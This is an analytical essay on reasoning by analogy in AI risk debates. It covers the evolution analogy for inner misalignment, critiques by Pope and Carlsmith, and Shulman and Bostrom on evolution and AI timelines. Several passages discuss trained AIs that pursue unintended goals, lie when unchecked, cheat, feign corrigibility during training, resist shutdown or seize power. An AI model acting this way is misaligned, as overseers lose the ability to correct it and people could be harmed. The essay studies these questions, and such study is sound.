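English law has a good example of how one critical feature can matter more than overall similarity. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not extend it to the case of a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane has far more in common with a lift than ginger beer does,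 but the critical feature was the lack of any chance to inspect.

A proof works in the same way. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is a constant, *c*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which calculus shows is largest when *x* = *c*/2. The critical features are the formula for the area, the fixed total and the rule for finding a maximum. A box whose edges have a fixed total length has a counterpart of each. Its volume is *xyz*, *x* + *y* + *z* is constant, and there is a similar rule for functions of two variables. It is therefore plausible that the cube has the largest volume, and it does. Most people would name the extra dimension first if asked how the two cases differ, but the proof doesn't depend on there being only two dimensions.

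Bartha lets an argument pass if we know that the target has at least one critical feature and do not know that it lacks any. He acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry on the subject that this may be too easy. An argument can pass partly because nobody has checked whether the target lacks a critical feature, which is a serious weakness when the target is a future AI we know little about. Norton adds that we still have to rely on our own judgement at crucial moments. Bartha agrees that his conditions are not a logic, and claims only that the conclusion of an argument that passes is worth investigating.

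### A procedure, and what goes wrong with it

Bartha's conditions and Norton's insistence on facts can be combined into five steps:

1. State the exact conclusion.
2. Say what produced the property in the source.
3. List the critical features, without which the property would not have arisen there.
4. Look for each critical feature in the target.
5. Name an observation that would break the analogy.

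**An exact conclusion** specifies the counterpart that the target is supposed to have and how confident the argument should make us that it has it. People often leave both vague. "AI is like a new species" might mean that AI systems will compete with us for resources, that they will reproduce, or only that they will surprise us. A conclusion is probably too vague if two people who accept the argument disagree about what it predicts, or if its advocate retreats to a milder version under criticism and later returns to the bold one.

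Explaining **what produced the property** is harder, because it is easy to pick something that merely accompanies it, as Reid did with the moons. Checking other cases of the same kind as the source often exposes this mistake. For example, brain size alone cannot explain human technology, because elephants have larger brains without comparable technology. Brain size may still be part of the explanation, but another factor is needed, and that factor belongs on the list of critical features.

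The usual mistake with **the list of critical features** is to write it with the target already in mind, so that it contains only what the two systems share. A list with no gaps is therefore a warning sign. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) argues from machine learning to economics. Programmers had limited success writing explicit rules for tasks such as translation, whereas networks trained towards a general objective did much better. The paper infers that companies, too, may behave better under broad principles, which people have to interpret, than under precise rules in which companies can find loopholes.

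LaCroix and Bengio list the similarities in a two-column table. For example, both kinds of system pursue a reward under constraints, and in both it is hard to specify everything we want from them. They judge the argument strong by the textbook guidelines but acknowledge that they have listed no differences. The first step in listing the critical features would be to ask why training worked better than rules. Part of the answer is that training adjusts a network over a very large number of examples, whereas a company may rarely face a judge. Companies can also lobby to change the rules, as LaCroix and Bengio mention, while an image classifier cannot lobby the engineers who choose its objective. Their conclusion about companies may still be right, but these differences could matter more than any of the similarities in their table.

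**Checking the target for each feature** shows whether it is present, missing or unknown. An unknown feature is easy to count as present by mistake, so it is better to write it down as an assumption. Another common mistake is to take a shared word for a shared feature. For example, a dog's reward is food, which the dog wants, while a language model's reward is only a number. Describing both features without the shared word shows whether they still match.

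**The observation that would break the analogy** must be one that people could make early enough to matter. If an advocate can explain every possible result, or would accept only the behaviour of a finished superintelligence as evidence, no one can test the argument in time. The observation can also concern the source. Finding that explorers had brought the Antarctic microbes with them would undermine the analogy with Mars without anyone going there.

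### When different insides don't matter

Sometimes the target does the same thing as the source by different means, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a missing feature. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, discussed this problem in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He distinguished an artefact's inner workings from the outer environment in which it has to achieve its goals. If its design suits the environment well, the environment largely determines how it behaves, and systems with many different inner workings would be *functionally equivalent*, meaning that they behave in the same way.

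Simon's example was the electricity in his house, which came from an early nuclear power station but obeyed the same equations as electricity from a coal plant or a windmill. According to Simon, we can expect such resemblance when the behaviour of interest depends on how the parts are organised and on only a few properties of the parts themselves. Some alignment researchers use this idea to decide when they can ignore internal differences between two systems. The systems must be functionally equivalent in the relevant respect, and it must be possible to describe that respect without describing how either is built.

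The fact that AI runs on silicon is therefore not a critical disanalogy by itself. A critic has to show that the property in question depends on something that brains have and silicon lacks. But systems can be equivalent in some circumstances and not in others. For example, whether a house gets its electricity from a windmill matters on a windless day. Arguments about AI risk are often about what a system will do in unfamiliar circumstances, so similar behaviour in familiar ones is not enough to justify ignoring internal differences.

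### Franklin's lightning rod

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and the fluid share. Both give light, of the same colour, and move quickly along a crooked path. Both pass through metals, persist in water or ice, and make a crack when they explode. Both can split objects, kill animals, melt metals and set things on fire, and both leave a smell of sulphur.

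Franklin's conclusion was specific. It gave lightning one further property, attraction to points, and he admitted that he didn't know whether lightning had it. He knew that points attract the electrical fluid, but he had no causal account connecting this with any of the twelve likenesses. Hesse's causal condition would therefore rule out his argument, even though the argument was reasonable.

Franklin's argument makes the most sense if we treat the twelve likenesses as signs that lightning and the electrical fluid are the same thing. If they are, lightning also has whatever property makes the fluid respond to points, and Franklin didn't have to know what that property was. On this reading, the only critical feature on his list is being electrical.

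Some of the similarities on Franklin's list are better evidence than others. Exploding gunpowder also gives light, makes a noise, splits objects, kills animals, sets things on fire and smells of sulphur. It shares half of the list with lightning, yet nobody would expect a pointed rod to attract it. Passing through metals is better evidence, because fewer things do it. Franklin also left out that lightning is enormously larger than a laboratory spark. Points might have attracted electricity only over a few inches, which would have made a rod on a roof useless, and nothing on his list could rule out that possibility.

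Franklin knew how to settle the matter. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. If a pointed rod had no effect on lightning, his prediction would be wrong, even if lightning and electricity smelled the same. He used the twelve likenesses only to justify running the experiment.

### From analogy to model

Once people have test results, they can start to judge a comparison as a model, by how well it fits those results. Bailer-Jones observed that many models begin as analogies. One example is the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus, which Norton describes in *The Material Theory of Induction*.

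In the 1930s physicists compared the particles of a nucleus to the molecules in a drop of liquid. Surface tension pulls a drop into a sphere, and they supposed that something similar holds a nucleus together. In 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used this idea to explain why a uranium nucleus can split after it captures a neutron, much as an unstable drop breaks up when tapped. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler then made the explanation quantitative. The protons in a nucleus repel one another, and in a large enough nucleus this repulsion overcomes the surface tension. For a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* particles in all, this happens when *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42. The most common form of uranium, with 92 protons and 238 particles, has a value of about 36, close enough to the limit that a modest disturbance can split it.

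John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed the similarities and differences between a drop and a nucleus in a treatise on nuclear physics. For example, the volume of both grows in proportion to the number of particles, but the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop behave much more like ordinary small objects. Blatt and Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was very superficial. They tested it by calculating what the model implied and comparing that with experiments, rather than by weighing the similarities against the differences. The model predicted the energy levels of nuclei badly but the limit for fission well, so physicists could rely on a superficial analogy for one purpose but not the other.

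## Evolution and human goals: will trained AIs want what they were trained for?

People who disagree about the evolution analogy often have different conclusions in mind. The modest conclusion is that a trained system can pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded, which researchers call *inner misalignment*. The bold conclusion is that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly have such a goal, and everyone would die as a result. Human evolution could be good evidence for the modest conclusion but poor evidence for the bold one.

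### Two versions of the argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the modest version. It distinguishes what a thing is for from what it aims at. A bottle cap is for keeping water in, because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything itself. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for plans or outputs that score well on an objective it represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for better connection strengths. If it produces a network that searches in this way, the network is an optimiser too, with an objective of its own.

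Nobody writes that second objective down. Let *B* be the objective developers use in training, *M* the objective the network pursues, and *θ* the network's connection strengths. On the simplifying assumption that the network is perfectly good at pursuing *M*, the relation is:

chosen *θ* = argmax over *θ* of E[*B*(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = argmax over *π* of E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)]

Here "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, E is an average over situations, and *π* is the network's behaviour. *B* scores only the behaviour, so two versions of *M* that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things will score equally well. Their behaviour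 will differ only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that natural selection has tuned. Humans also make plans, so they can do things that none of their ancestors did, such as building computers. But the objective in a human brain differs from the one that selection worked by, so a person who decides not to have children may do well by their own objective and badly by selection's. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it won't survive intense scrutiny. If humans are a genuine case of inner misalignment, that is enough to prove it possible, but one case can't show how often it happens.

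The objective in this comparison is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is how far an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. Relatives matter because some social species have members that never reproduce, a puzzle Rubin (2024) mentions in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*. A worker ant can still spread her genes by raising her sisters, who share many of them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this as a rule. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an *r* of a half, so the gene tends to spread if giving up one child lets a sister raise three more, since 1.5 is greater than 1.

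By this standard, people pass up enormous opportunities. A man who donates to sperm banks as often as he can may have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, yet very few men want to. Couples use contraception to have sex without having children. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Sex and sweetness are *proxies*, things that accompanied reproductive success in the past and that people came to pursue for their own sake.

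According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to argue against the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study early humans and work out that humans will crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might reasonably predict that people's favourite food will be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would be unlikely to predict ice cream, let alone sucralose.

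To get from there to extinction, the book adds that developers will find some of these complications hard to notice and hard to fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built further AIs. Critics who treat the evolution analogy as the whole argument leave these premises out. Still, the book relies heavily on the comparison, and the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says he keeps returning to it because human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence.

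Human evolution is the only example of its kind, so nobody can compare it with others to find out which of its features caused the gap between fitness and human goals. People have proposed four explanations, each with a different feature as the critical one.

### Selection works on behaviour

Natural selection can favour a motive only through what the motive makes an organism do. If one of our ancestors ate because she was hungry and another ate the same things because she had calculated the effect on her descendants, selection could not favour either over the other.

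Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of the same problem. In a training environment, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp always comes on ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects agents for what they do, so it doesn't favor either one, even though the ten-second delay contains enough information to work out that the reward comes from the lamp.

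This explains why selection allowed proxies but not why it favoured them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that an injury now would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain gets the right answer immediately and can spend its effort on planning. The saving is larger in a complex environment, where there is more to work out and more proxies to choose from. It lasts only as long as the proxy reliably correlates with fitness.

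AI training shares the critical feature, since developers mostly score a model's outputs, and a model can give a good answer for many reasons. It is less clear how far training shares the pressure towards proxies. A pretrained language model already has a great deal of information about cause and effect, so it may not need a built-in aversion to predict that an action would upset the user. A model could also easily work from the developers' actual aim if pretraining has already given it a compact representation of that aim.

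Counting the goals that would produce the same behaviour in training doesn't settle how likely training is to produce the intended one. Defenders of the evolution argument often point out that there are a huge number of such goals, and conclude that the chance of getting the intended one must be tiny. But training doesn't pick from them at random. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, and a complicated goal that happens to fit may never arise. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several unintended goals will usually be simpler than any version of the intended one. They may be right, but that depends on which goals are simple for a network.

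### Genes shape how people learn

A second explanation is that natural selection had hardly any direct control over what people want. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope describes how the animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning during their lives, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Differences in reproduction slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation, which starts learning from the beginning. Pope was writing about the "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI abilities that leaves safety training behind, but the same cycle matters for goals.

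Genes influence the brain's layout, its rules for learning and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. A person's values form over a lifetime from whatever that person happens to experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify the hundred trillion or so connections in a brain one by one. Critics of the evolution analogy compare selection to someone who wants a plane to land at a certain airport but doesn't know where the airport is and can only change the shape of the fuselage before take-off.

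On this explanation, the critical feature of evolution is that selection acts on the instructions for a learner. AI training lacks this feature, because gradient descent adjusts, throughout training, the connections that produce the model's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues note this difference, calling DNA an "information funnel" that current training does not have. They also think the funnel made goal-directed brains more likely, since a general ability to plan can be encoded more compactly than a long list of separate habits. If so, reasoning from evolution may lead us to overestimate both how readily gradient descent produces systems with objectives of their own and how badly those objectives will fit the training objective.

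Defenders reply that gradient descent has no separately labelled values to adjust. It makes whatever small changes reduce the error, and these can accumulate into a tangle of drives, much as mutations did. That seems correct, but it relies on the first explanation, selection on behaviour, and doesn't answer Pope's point about the second. Direct adjustment gives developers much finer control over what a model does in the situations they train it on, but it doesn't let them choose why the model does it.

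### A goal that nobody could think of

Our ancestors also could not have wanted to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. Pope gives this as the main reason for the gap between human goals and fitness in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky had raised the puzzle earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which asks why humans have any motive except fitness when their brains can work out how an action affects reproduction. Part of the answer is that people have understood natural selection for less than two hundred years. Nothing that early humans saw or heard would have revealed DNA to them, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of genetics. It is much easier to give a brain goals about food and pain, because the senses already detect them.

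Language models are in a very different position, as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, emphasised in a December 2025 talk in which he spoke for himself and not his employer. A model's motives can draw on the human concepts it picked up in pretraining, and the personas that models adopt already seem able to track goodness and badness. He calls this a notable disanalogy with natural selection. If humans don't want what evolution selected for because they lacked a concept of it, then AI training lacks a critical feature of the human case and the analogy fails.

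Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply. Our ancestors may not have had the concept of fitness, but they knew what children and grandchildren were. Selection could have made people care enormously about the number of their grandchildren and very little about art, gossip or honey. It didn't, so having the concept of a grandchild was not enough to produce that goal.

Critics answer that grandchildren arrive decades after the acts that lead to them, so a brain that learns from reward has little chance of connecting the two, whereas sweetness follows a bite of honey at once. They add that people do care more about children and kin than about their genes, as one would expect if the concepts available to people affect what they come to value. AI developers can reward an honest answer as soon as a model gives it, so even the grandchildren example matches AI training only partly.

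This exchange weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it. It is much easier to train a system towards a goal that it can represent, but a system can represent a goal without wanting it. A model has concepts of honesty, flattery and getting a high score, and the same training rewards may be consistent with pursuing any of them.

### New surroundings

The last explanation is the most familiar. After people invented sucralose and contraception, they could satisfy their desires for sweetness and sex without taking in calories or conceiving children, although the desires had hardly changed.

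The critical feature here is that the system later acts in circumstances different from those in which it was selected. AI shares this feature, since users constantly put models in situations that no developer anticipated. Defenders of the analogy argue that the most dangerous change for AI would also resemble the one humans went through. Technology changed people's surroundings, but it also gave them far more ways to get what they wanted, including ways that bypass whatever selection had favoured. An AI that became able to overpower the people in charge of it would likewise gain options it never had as an assistant. Developers could hardly test in advance how it would use those options, because they would have to either give it real power or convince it that it had some.

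But evolution had no developer thinking ahead. Developers can expose a model to a wide range of situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also examine its internal workings to a limited extent, and change the training when they find a problem. Some critics therefore think selective breeding is a closer comparison. If people had carefully bred humans for friendliness over many generations and kept checking the results, the humans would probably be friendly in most situations we can imagine.

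One reply to the breeding comparison uses the tiger. Tigers hide in green undergrowth but are bright orange. Deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from them never removed the orange. In the same way, training may remove only the faults that developers can detect. But developers, unlike deer, can deliberately look for what they have been missing. How much the changed surroundings matter for AI depends on whether developers look in the right places, and the circumstances in which an AI could take power are the hardest to include in that search.

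### What evolution corresponds to

Some of these disagreements come from matching evolution to AI development in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares match natural selection with gradient descent. Pope and others match it with the work of researchers, who try out network layouts and training methods and keep what works. In their version, a training run corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning.

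| In humans | If selection is like gradient descent | If selection is like the research field |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' choice among designs and methods |
| The genome | The network's connection strengths | The layout, the learning rule and the reward |
| Learning in a lifetime | Whatever the AI learns after training | Gradient descent |
| A person's values | The AI's goals in use | The AI's goals at the end of training |

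The choice changes what the examples mean. In the middle column, liking ice cream is an unforeseen result that appeared after training ended. In the right-hand column, a person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. On this reading, the system ends up wanting something its training rewarded, so the example is not a warning about reinforcement learning.

The right-hand column matches the mechanisms better. A brain starts with connections that encode little about the world and adjusts them step by step, partly by predicting what comes next and partly through reward. Developers make a language model in roughly the same way. Natural selection has no counterpart to a gradient. It acts on random changes in whole organisms and updates once per generation.

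The middle column can still be defended. Some textbooks define reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to find a good policy for an environment, which is broad enough to include evolution. Evolution is an odd learning process, but it is a fair counterexample to the claim that no system that learns from reward could come to want something else. Its oddities matter a great deal, though, when the claim is about what a particular kind of training will probably produce.

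The problem also remains if we compare AI training to learning within a person's lifetime instead of to evolution. People often decline things that would give their brains the most reward, such as heroin, so what they value differs from what their own learning rewarded. Their values also differ from fitness. An AI's goals could likewise differ both from its training reward and from what its developers had in mind when they chose that reward.

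Those who favour the right-hand column usually think the second of these gaps will be much smaller for AI, because developers can choose the training data, reward particular actions and check the results within months. They estimate that training is at least ten thousand times faster than evolution, since selection needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in a mammal. Their opponents compare a five-month training run with a fifty-year human lifetime, which makes training only about a hundred times faster, and add that an AI reads and thinks far more in five months than a person does. The argument depends on the quality of the feedback, which neither figure measures, because even a developer who corrects a model every day can correct only the errors they recognise.

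### Whether humans are a failure at all

Some critics reject an assumption about evolution shared by everyone discussed so far, that selection aimed at one thing and people turned out to want another.

One objection is that fitness is a measure of selection and was never its target. Before the Industrial Revolution, pale peppered moths were common in England because birds struggled to see them. Soot then darkened the surroundings and selection favoured dark moths, until the air became cleaner and pale moths regained the advantage. A biologist can say that fitness rose in each period, but selection favoured the opposite colour each time. Some bacteria go through longer cycles. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which leaves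 the population vulnerable to the next strain that makes the poison.

Developers who train a network to classify pictures, by contrast, reward the same thing throughout. According to this objection, we should compare human goals with the traits that selection favoured, such as curiosity, affection and a taste for sugar, all of which people still have. Even family planning is old. Foragers had fewer children than farmers and sometimes killed or neglected infants they could not support, so people may always have weighed children against other things. It would be encouraging if AIs kept the drives we gave them as faithfully as people have kept theirs.

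The objection is right about the biology. In the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby stopped describing humans as fitness maximisers and described them instead as carrying out many separate adaptations. But the replies show that inner misalignment doesn't depend on humans being fitness maximisers. Infanticide was never a substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. And even if selection favoured only a collection of drives, some of those drives are abstract enough to produce completely new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death had existed for a very long time before they led people, within two centuries, to eradicate smallpox. Nobody could have predicted the vaccination campaign from what early humans did when they were ill.

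The critics reply that people in the distant past would be amazed by how healers had rid the world of a disease, but would understand the motive perfectly, and many would cheer. New behaviour is alarming only if the people who instilled the drive would object to it. The disagreement then depends on whether drives that look good in training still look good once the human or AI that has them can do much more. That is a better question than whether evolution has goals, which it plainly doesn't. If we put ourselves in the place of whatever did the selecting, the eradication of smallpox is an encouraging example and contraception is a discouraging one.

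Other critics accept fitness as the standard but deny that humans fall short of it. They see human intelligence as a great success for our genes, since there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. They consider it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because selection works by trying many variants, most of them imperfect, and so we should judge the species as a whole.

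Opponents reply that human history so far fits many standards of success. It is consistent with a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules, and equally consistent with one that rewards copies of the same information in any medium. If people one day moved their minds onto computers, the outcome would be a disaster by the first standard and possibly a triumph by the second. We can't tell from our success to date which standard we are "aligned" with. Those who see humans as a success answer that nobody has moved onto a computer, and that speculation about the future isn't evidence about evolution. That is a fair answer, but it also limits their own conclusion, because human numbers so far aren't evidence about what humans will do with much greater power.

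Suppose there were only one superintelligent AI, and it cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. One defender of the optimistic view conceded that this would carry a fairly high risk of disaster. He expects many AIs, though, each roughly but imperfectly on our side, whose differences would cancel out. This may happen if their faults are independent, but it is less likely if most of them are copies of a few models, since copies have the same faults. His optimism therefore depends on an assumption about how many AIs there will be and how power will be divided among them, and evidence from human evolution can't support that assumption.

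People still want much of what serves fitness. Most hope to have children and love them when they do. Defenders of the analogy use two thought experiments to question how far this goes. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that guides you to safe places with plenty of food and leaves you with slightly more descendants. In the other, your children could exchange their DNA for some other material and otherwise carry on as before. Most people would refuse the surgeon's offer with horror, and would still love their children after the exchange. They care about their children, and spreading genes is a by-product.

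These examples show that people don't maximise fitness, which few biologists would dispute. They don't settle the much more contentious claim that an AI which cared about goodness the way we care about fitness would create a terrible future.

### Whether the human case adds anything

Training ensures at most that a system behaves in certain ways in certain situations, and many different goals would lead it to do so. This is the general reason to expect unintended goals, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with human evolution. For example, if developers reward a model for truthful answers to questions whose answers they know, they may get a truthful model, but they may also get one that lies only when they can't check.

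We can therefore reasonably ask whether the fact that people care about things besides their genes gives us any additional reason to worry about AI. Arguably, the opposite would be more worrying. If humans cared only about maximising their genetic fitness, we would have learned that selection tends to produce single-minded maximisers, and AI training might do the same.

To learn from the human case, we would have to look at particular values and ask how well each has carried over to new circumstances. One example is the reluctance to kill. People who attacked others at random must often have died or become outcasts before they could have children. Killing was still sometimes advantageous, and one high estimate is that there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors. As a result, most people are strongly reluctant to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it. But a large enough incentive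 can overcome this reluctance, a small minority hardly feel it, and it seems weaker when the method is unlike anything our ancestors knew, so that launching a drone strike is easier than killing with a rock. This would be mildly encouraging if we hoped to make AIs peaceful by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

Sceptics doubt that the comparison with human evolution tells us much in either direction. We know very little about the conditions in which our ancestors lived, but a good deal about what a language model is trained on. Researchers can therefore use models to study how learned values carry over to new situations, and have begun to do so with small agents and language models. The human case seems to matter mainly to people who believe either that a system that learns from reward can't end up with a different goal, or that the simplest goal consistent with training is always the intended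 one. Humans are a counterexample to both. The fact that humans use contraception should probably do little to change the mind of someone who already accepts that training doesn't settle which goals a system learns.

### From unintended goals to catastrophe

Carlsmith finds it plausible that future AIs will have strange goals, but he thinks this isn't enough to establish Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. As he reconstructs their argument, AIs made by anything like current methods will have a complex tangle of alien drives, and the world they most want will be basically worthless to us. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world will end up that way, because superintelligent AIs will be powerful enough to take over and get what they most want.

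He has some doubts about the alien drives too. Many people became more pessimistic in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, behaved in bizarre and hostile ways. Fewer became more optimistic when later assistants mostly behaved well, although their good behavior is also evidence if Sydney's bad behavior was. As evidence for such drives, he quotes a model's private reasoning, in which it considers whether to cheat amid repetitive near-gibberish about "illusions" and "watchers". He admits that this looks like an alien mind that might betray its users, but he isn't sure how to interpret it.

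Carlsmith's main objection is to the inference that if an AI's values are alien, the future it creates will be worthless. He sees this as a new version of an older argument, sometimes called the fragility of value. According to that argument, if a machine has almost all human values but lacks, for example, our dislike of boredom, and it reshapes the universe as hard as it can, it may make the universe perfectly monotonous. Carlsmith finds this fairly convincing as an argument against appointing an all-powerful ruler. It applies to human rulers too, since few of us would trust any person with unlimited power. But he thinks that developers are not trying to build such a ruler, and should not try. They are trying to make assistants that follow instructions safely and let people correct them or switch them off, a property researchers call *corrigibility*.

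An assistant can be strange and still meet that standard. Image classifiers are plainly alien in some ways. A person can slightly change a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. It doesn't follow that an alien AI will behave strangely on the inputs that matter most, or that its strangeness will take the form of seizing power. Carlsmith thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't establish either step. He knows of no argument that corrigibility is as fragile as value, so that the slightest flaw would destroy it.

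Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI doesn't have to want us dead to kill us. If it doesn't care about us at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. On this view, an AI's goals don't have to be strange in any particular way to lead to disaster, because nearly any goal could use more resources. Defenders add that a partial match between an AI's goals and ours wouldn't protect us, since the best way to satisfy a goal is often an extreme one, and similar goals call for different outcomes at the extremes. For example, sweetness came with nutrition in fruit, but sucralose is sweet without being nutritious.

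Carlsmith accepts some of this. He agrees that an AI that pursues any long-term outcome tenaciously and creatively will have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain power, and he regards this as the central difficulty in making a corrigible AI. When an audience member suggested that a superintelligence would inevitably rule the universe, he replied that this assumes nobody can build a safe superintelligence that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to that assumption, because they think some faults will stay hidden until an AI is too powerful to correct.

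Human evolution provides little evidence about this last disagreement. Carlsmith observes that people are not very corrigible, since they resist being shut down or brainwashed, yet they mostly live alongside others without trying to kill everyone. Humans evolved without an overseer whose corrections they could accept or reject, whereas developers can reward an AI for accepting correction. But an AI that accepts correction only while resistance would fail may behave the same throughout training as one that accepts it willingly, and the reward would then favour neither.

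## Brains and evolution as evidence of how soon and how fast AI becomes capable

People also use human evolution and the human brain to argue about when AI will match people and how suddenly. The simplest argument, the *existence argument*, is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air can fly long before anybody built an aeroplane.

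*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution produced intelligence through a blind process, which suggests that the problem isn't extremely hard and that engineers will probably solve it with their own methods. In the second, engineers could rerun evolution on a computer by generating simulated creatures, keeping the most intelligent and varying them.

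Rerunning evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. To simulate a billion years of activity in that many neurons within one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of what happened in evolution, such as the development of immune systems, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

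In the remaining version of the argument, engineers use their own methods. This version needs the further premise that if evolution did something without great difficulty, engineers can do it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence about evolution can't establish this premise, because it is a claim about engineers.

### Would we notice if intelligence were rare?

Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces a species as intelligent as ours. Members of that species would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, because only planets where it succeeds have anyone who can ask the question. Given this *observation selection effect*, they can't tell from their own planet's success alone whether success is common or rare.

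How much this weakens the existence argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know this setup and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

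Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only one person in a hundred is, so finding yourself there makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours possibilities in which more people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

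The existence argument is strong if one accepts the self-indication assumption. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolves easily, and under this assumption that outweighs almost any evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. But the same reasoning has the strange implication that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that we live in one.

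Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved isn't evidence either way about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we need evidence that a selection effect couldn't have produced. Clever animals outside our own line of descent are one example. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants became clever on other branches. Our existence doesn't require any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that evolving a fairly clever brain from a simple nervous system isn't very hard.

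Human intelligence may still have depended on luck that this evidence doesn't reveal. The wormlike ancestor that octopuses and humans share already had neurons, which may have been very unlikely to evolve. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human intelligence, just as making a chess program better at chess doesn't make it able to do science.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Suppose our ancestors had to pass *n* "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, the chance that evolution completes them within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is roughly *f*ⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *f* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps the chance is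 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With twenty it is about 1%, so we would be surprisingly early. The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection weakens the existence argument, but not severely. That seems right, but the argument is best suited to answering someone who thinks that human-level AI is impossible or would take a miracle. It gives no evidence about when anyone will build it.

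### Counting the brain's computation

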